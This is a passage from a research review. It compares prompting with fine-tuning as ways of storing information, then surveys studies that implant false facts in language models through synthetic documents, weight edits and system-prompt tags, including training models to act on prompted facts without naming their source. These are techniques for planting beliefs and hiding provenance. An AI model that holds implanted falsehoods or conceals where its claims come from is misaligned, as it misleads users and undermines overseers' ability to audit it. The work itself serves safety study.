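A gap that survives so many training methods might mean that the weights have no room for the text. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a way to check this by measuring both routes in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, encoding that answer takes three bits. If a text raises the probability to 1/2, the answer takes one bit, so the text has saved two. On average, the saving obeys an exact equation, whether the information is in the prompt or in the weights:

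$$\text{bits saved} = \text{bits stored about the answer} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, which even an uninformative text can provide. The worked examples of unrelated updates that taught code models to expect new arguments probably had this effect. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best one possible from what it has stored.

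The equation sets a ceiling for each route. A prompt can save no more bits than the part of the data that fits in the context window contains about the answer, plus prior repair. Fine-tuning can save no more than the whole of the data contains about the answer, plus prior repair, and it also can't store more than the trained weights can hold. If fine-tuning saves more than the prompt's ceiling, it beats every prompt confined to that window. If the prompt saves more than the update's storage capacity plus prior repair, no update of that size can catch up, however much data it trains on. Between those cases, the ceilings don't settle which route is better, and finding out requires comparing them on new questions.

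Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer trained on regression problems, where they could calculate the ceilings. Fine-tuning began to do better than prompting at 128 training examples when the window held 8 examples, and at 256 when it held 16. When all the examples fitted in the window, prompting did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. The ceilings determined which method should do better in 25 of 64 comparisons, and that method did better in all 25 when measured.

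Suppose the whole text fits in the prompt, the model's internal record of it keeps everything, and the text can save at most 10 bits. If the model saves 7 bits with the text in its prompt, the other 3 are decoding loss, because no information was missing. Fine-tuning on the same text can't save more than 10 bits either, so it can beat the prompt by at most 3. If a fine-tuned model saves 9 bits, the prompted model left at least 2 unused. Chlon and Huang found such an advantage in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Fine-tuning it on four Shakespeare passages that fitted in its window saved 0.35 to 0.55 more bits per token than putting them in the prompt. They attribute this to prior repair that the model failed to make from the prompt.

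The same reasoning would explain how Gemini could do better after training on its own inferences than with the whole dataset in its prompt, but only under certain conditions. The memory, whether in the prompt or in the weights, must depend only on the data and chance, not on the test questions. Ye's experiments broke this rule by choosing the checkpoint with the best test score. The fine-tuned model must also have no outside source of information, which rules out GPT-3.5's continuations and Ye's practice problems. The equation describes averages over data and questions from a known kind of source, and the window argument also assumes that examples and questions are drawn independently from one task. Encoding answers in fewer bits also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On one table of data, a model that read the examples from its prompt used fewer bits than a trained model whose answers were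 slightly more accurate.

Chlon and Huang also derive a minimum KL divergence between teacher and student in context distillation. If the teacher's answers to a set of questions reveal 100 bits about a text and the student's update can store 60, the total divergence can't fall below 40 bits. Storage is unlikely to be the limit in the experiments with short texts, though. CLIK's add-on has 21.2 million 16-bit numbers, or about 340 million bits. The longest passages it trained on were 2,048 tokens, which contain at most about 35,000 bits, since each token is one of roughly 150,000 possibilities. The add-on can hold nearly ten thousand times that much, so the remaining gap must come from what the hypernetwork writes into it or from how the model uses it.

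## Implanted false facts: a case where training goes deeper than the prompt

The experiments so far measured whether a model could state or use a new fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a model keeps to a new fact when challenged. Training on a large set of documents did better on this test than a prompt.

The implanted facts were deliberately false, because safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept a false statement, such as that nobody is testing it, to see how it then behaves. Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. "Belief" here means a pattern in a model's answers and hidden states, whether or not the model has convictions.

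### Three ways to implant a fact

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts of four kinds.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example | Relation to what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Contradicts common knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and grows stronger | Contradicts expert knowledge |
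| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reverses a real event from the period the training text covers |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Concerns a time after the training text ends |

The researchers had a few paragraphs describing each fact, with supporting details such as vote counts or invented studies. They then tried three methods of making the model accept the fact.

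The first was a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote many versions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. This worked better than pasting in the description itself.

The second was AlphaEdit, which rewrites one MLP weight matrix, as ROME does, but can write many associations at once. Let *k*ᵢ be the vector that the subject of fact *i* produces at the chosen layer, and *v*ᵢ the output that would make the model give the new answer. The change Δ to the matrix *W* should satisfy two conditions as nearly as possible:

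$$(W + \Delta)\,k_i = v_i, \qquad \Delta\,k_0 = 0$$

The first writes the new facts. The second protects old ones by limiting the edit to directions that unrelated text does not use. Here, *k*₀ stands for the vectors that 20,000 Wikipedia passages produce.

The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote about 40,000 documents for each fact, all of which treated the fact as established. At roughly 500 tokens each, the documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80. The researchers trained with LoRA on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

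### Using the fact

One group of tests asked questions that depend on the implanted fact without stating it. Some were Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from a chain of plausible guesses. For example, a model that accepts 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes should allow for faster oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

System prompts and training on documents both passed these tests, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked which courses a finance degree should require, the prompted model and the document-trained model both recommended psychology and cited the invented research. The model edited with AlphaEdit compared the options and never mentioned the research.

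AlphaEdit did far better in Shi's tests, but each of those edits linked one subject to one object, such as gelato to Portugal. The false facts here are short stories, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut each one into single claims. A claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" has too little context to connect with the others, and a longer version ties the edit to the wrong words. Rewording each claim in more ways did not help.

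Despite this failure, a small change to the weights can hold such a story. After ten passes through the documents, a LoRA add-on with a single pair of vectors per matrix implanted the facts well.

The implanted facts did not depend on the wording of the training text. The documents were all in English, yet the models gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

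Training on documents does not always change a model's behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training shifted the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on other tasks. On contested issues like these, a fact rarely determines what to do as clearly as a baking temperature does.

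### Holding on to it

The methods differed most when the researchers challenged the implanted facts. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over several turns.

Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment. When the system prompt said it had passed, the model, warned about false training, answered that voters had defeated it. The document-trained model, given the same warning, repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate, the document-trained model found explanations for every objection, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was incoherent.

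Longer reasoning, even at 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on a Qwen3-32B model trained on documents. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. By contrast, the Qwen model that Gao and colleagues edited rejected an implausible new fact while reasoning.

The difference probably arises because a fact in the prompt has a visible source, and the original fact is still in the weights. If a warning casts doubt on the prompt, the model can fall back on the original fact, which is arguably the right response. Training changes the weights and doesn't necessarily record where a statement came from.

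Slocum and colleagues tested this almost directly by adding a notice to every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted all but the egregious facts about as well as training on documents without the notice.

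Training did fail to implant the false facts when the researchers switched to conversations whose system prompt stated those facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suspect that this training changed only how the model plays a role. Contextual shadowing may have contributed, since the facts were already in the prompt. It can't be the whole explanation, because documents with notices that summarised the false fact still taught it.

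Even the document-trained models gave the false answer much less often when a simulated web search returned the true account. A search result with the false account made the original model give that answer more often, by about as much. Facts implanted by training therefore withstood argument and suspicion better than facts given in a system prompt, but they did not withstand an authoritative text in the prompt.

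### Reading truth from hidden states

The third measure uses a truth probe, which estimates from the hidden state *h* at the end of a statement the probability that the model represents the statement as true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researchers fitted the weights *w* and *b* on 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics such as companies and plants, and applied the probe to the implanted facts. After document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the real version as false, except for the egregious facts. System prompts had much the same effect, so a prompt can change how a model represents a fact while the prompt is present.

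In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts stop the probe from succeeding just by detecting traces of synthetic text.

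These probes flagged most of the falsehoods, but missed all the facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Even so, a flag is only weak evidence that the model treats a claim as false. One such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have learned the documents' style.

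False facts were harder to implant when they were less plausible. When the researchers showed a model both the true and false accounts of an egregious fact and asked which was true, neither prompting nor training on documents worked well at making it choose the false one. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer predicted the results with an *r*² of about 0.6 on most measures. For one egregious fact, training on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same number of updates, cut the rate of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%. The same change had little effect on more plausible facts.

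### Why the earlier results still hold

Slocum and colleagues compared one system prompt with tens of thousands of documents that apply the fact in different settings. Measuring the gap between the two routes would require giving both the same text. Onoe and colleagues trained on one sentence for five updates, while a pass through 40,000 documents takes about 5,000 updates. The false answers typically emerged only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

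In one variant, which comes closer to an equal comparison, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description. It answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but did much worse on tests that required using the fact. Paraphrases of invented news gave similar results. The varied documents spell out some of the fact's implications, much as Lampinen and colleagues wrote out inferences before training.

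The tests also measure different things. The earlier experiments found that models used a fact better when it was in the prompt. Here, the prompt roughly matched training on documents in that respect, but it did worse at getting the model to maintain the fact when challenged, which most of the earlier experiments never tested. A model can answer every question about a passage correctly and still drop the passage's claims when a user objects.

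Unlike facts about invented people, these facts compete with an answer the model already has. Training has to weaken the old answer as well as add a new one, which is probably one reason egregious facts needed the most documents.

### A fact in the prompt, a habit in the weights

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make facts in the prompt go as deep as facts implanted by training. They put a false fact inside a marked tag in the system prompt and counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source in either its answer or its reasoning.

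The untrained Qwen3-8B rarely did this. On one set of 80 facts, it followed the tag in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without mentioning where the fact came from. On the simple questions in the main test, its success rate was 9%.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about other false facts. Each document followed a tag containing its fact, and the loss covered only the document. The model treated facts it had never seen as its own knowledge in 65% of cases after training on 100 facts, and in 86% after 10,000. The rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts.

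Contextual shadowing should keep such training from putting much of each fact into the weights. Sutradhar and Roger wanted this result and chose their learning rate to get it. Without the tag, the model did not accept the false facts at that rate, but it did at rates two and four times higher. They also had to add ordinary untagged questions, because training on the documents alone affected the model's answers even without the tag.

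Training therefore stored in the weights a way of treating tagged text, while the facts still came from the prompt. In Cook and colleagues' experiments with functions, practice on some items similarly transferred to others.

The researchers used a Jacobian lens to check whether the model still represented the facts as false. The lens translates a hidden state into the words that state makes the model more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the lens's top ten at the point where the tag closes.

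| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | False | 0.534 |
| Untrained | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | That false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | New true fact | 0.010 |

Differences between the experiments may explain why the untrained model's high count seems to conflict with the truth probes, which rated prompted falsehoods as true. The probe experiment used the most persuasive of many system prompts, while the tag holds only a bare sentence. The models and measurement methods also differ.

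The low counts after tag training also call for caution. The count fell for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag too, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the training made the model less inclined to flag falsehoods in its instructions generally. Nor did the count predict which facts the tag-trained model would defend.

### Where the tag falls short

Training on documents about the fact itself still worked better in several tests. It did better on questions that assumed the true fact, such as one about ferry routes past New York's skyline when the tagged fact put the city in the Himalayas. It also did better when a user objected twice, though the tag-trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of those conversations, compared with 0.6% for the untrained model.

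Facts dated after the model's cutoff were a weak point in every test of the tag, although they were among the easiest to implant with documents. Old knowledge doesn't interfere with either method, but a model with no memory of an event apparently attributes it, correctly, to the prompt.

Model size may be another obstacle. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged facts in about 90% of cases, but it did so without naming the prompt in at most 20%. Qwen3-8B, trained on 4,000 facts, also did worse on facts from outside sources, treating about 60% of them as its own knowledge, compared with 76% of the researchers' own facts.

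Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag narrowed some of these differences. But the reward was nearly the same as Sutradhar and Roger's main measure, so they warn that the training may only have taught the model not to mention the tag.

### What document training costs

Training a model on documents about one fact can make it bring up that fact where it doesn't belong. After training on a false account of the drug Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug when asked for advice about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this. Starting each document with a fixed tag that was excluded from the loss also reduced it, because the model learned to produce such text mainly after the tag.

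A less visible side effect is that the model gets worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real entities and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. They scored separation as the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the invented ones.

| Qwen3-8B | Real entities | Invented entities | Separation |
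|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models remained sure of real things but became much more likely to accept invented ones, including ones unrelated to the implanted fact. Training with the tag caused less of this damage, perhaps because the model learned to accept strange claims mainly when the tag introduces them. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within noise of the original model's, so those tests would not have revealed the change.
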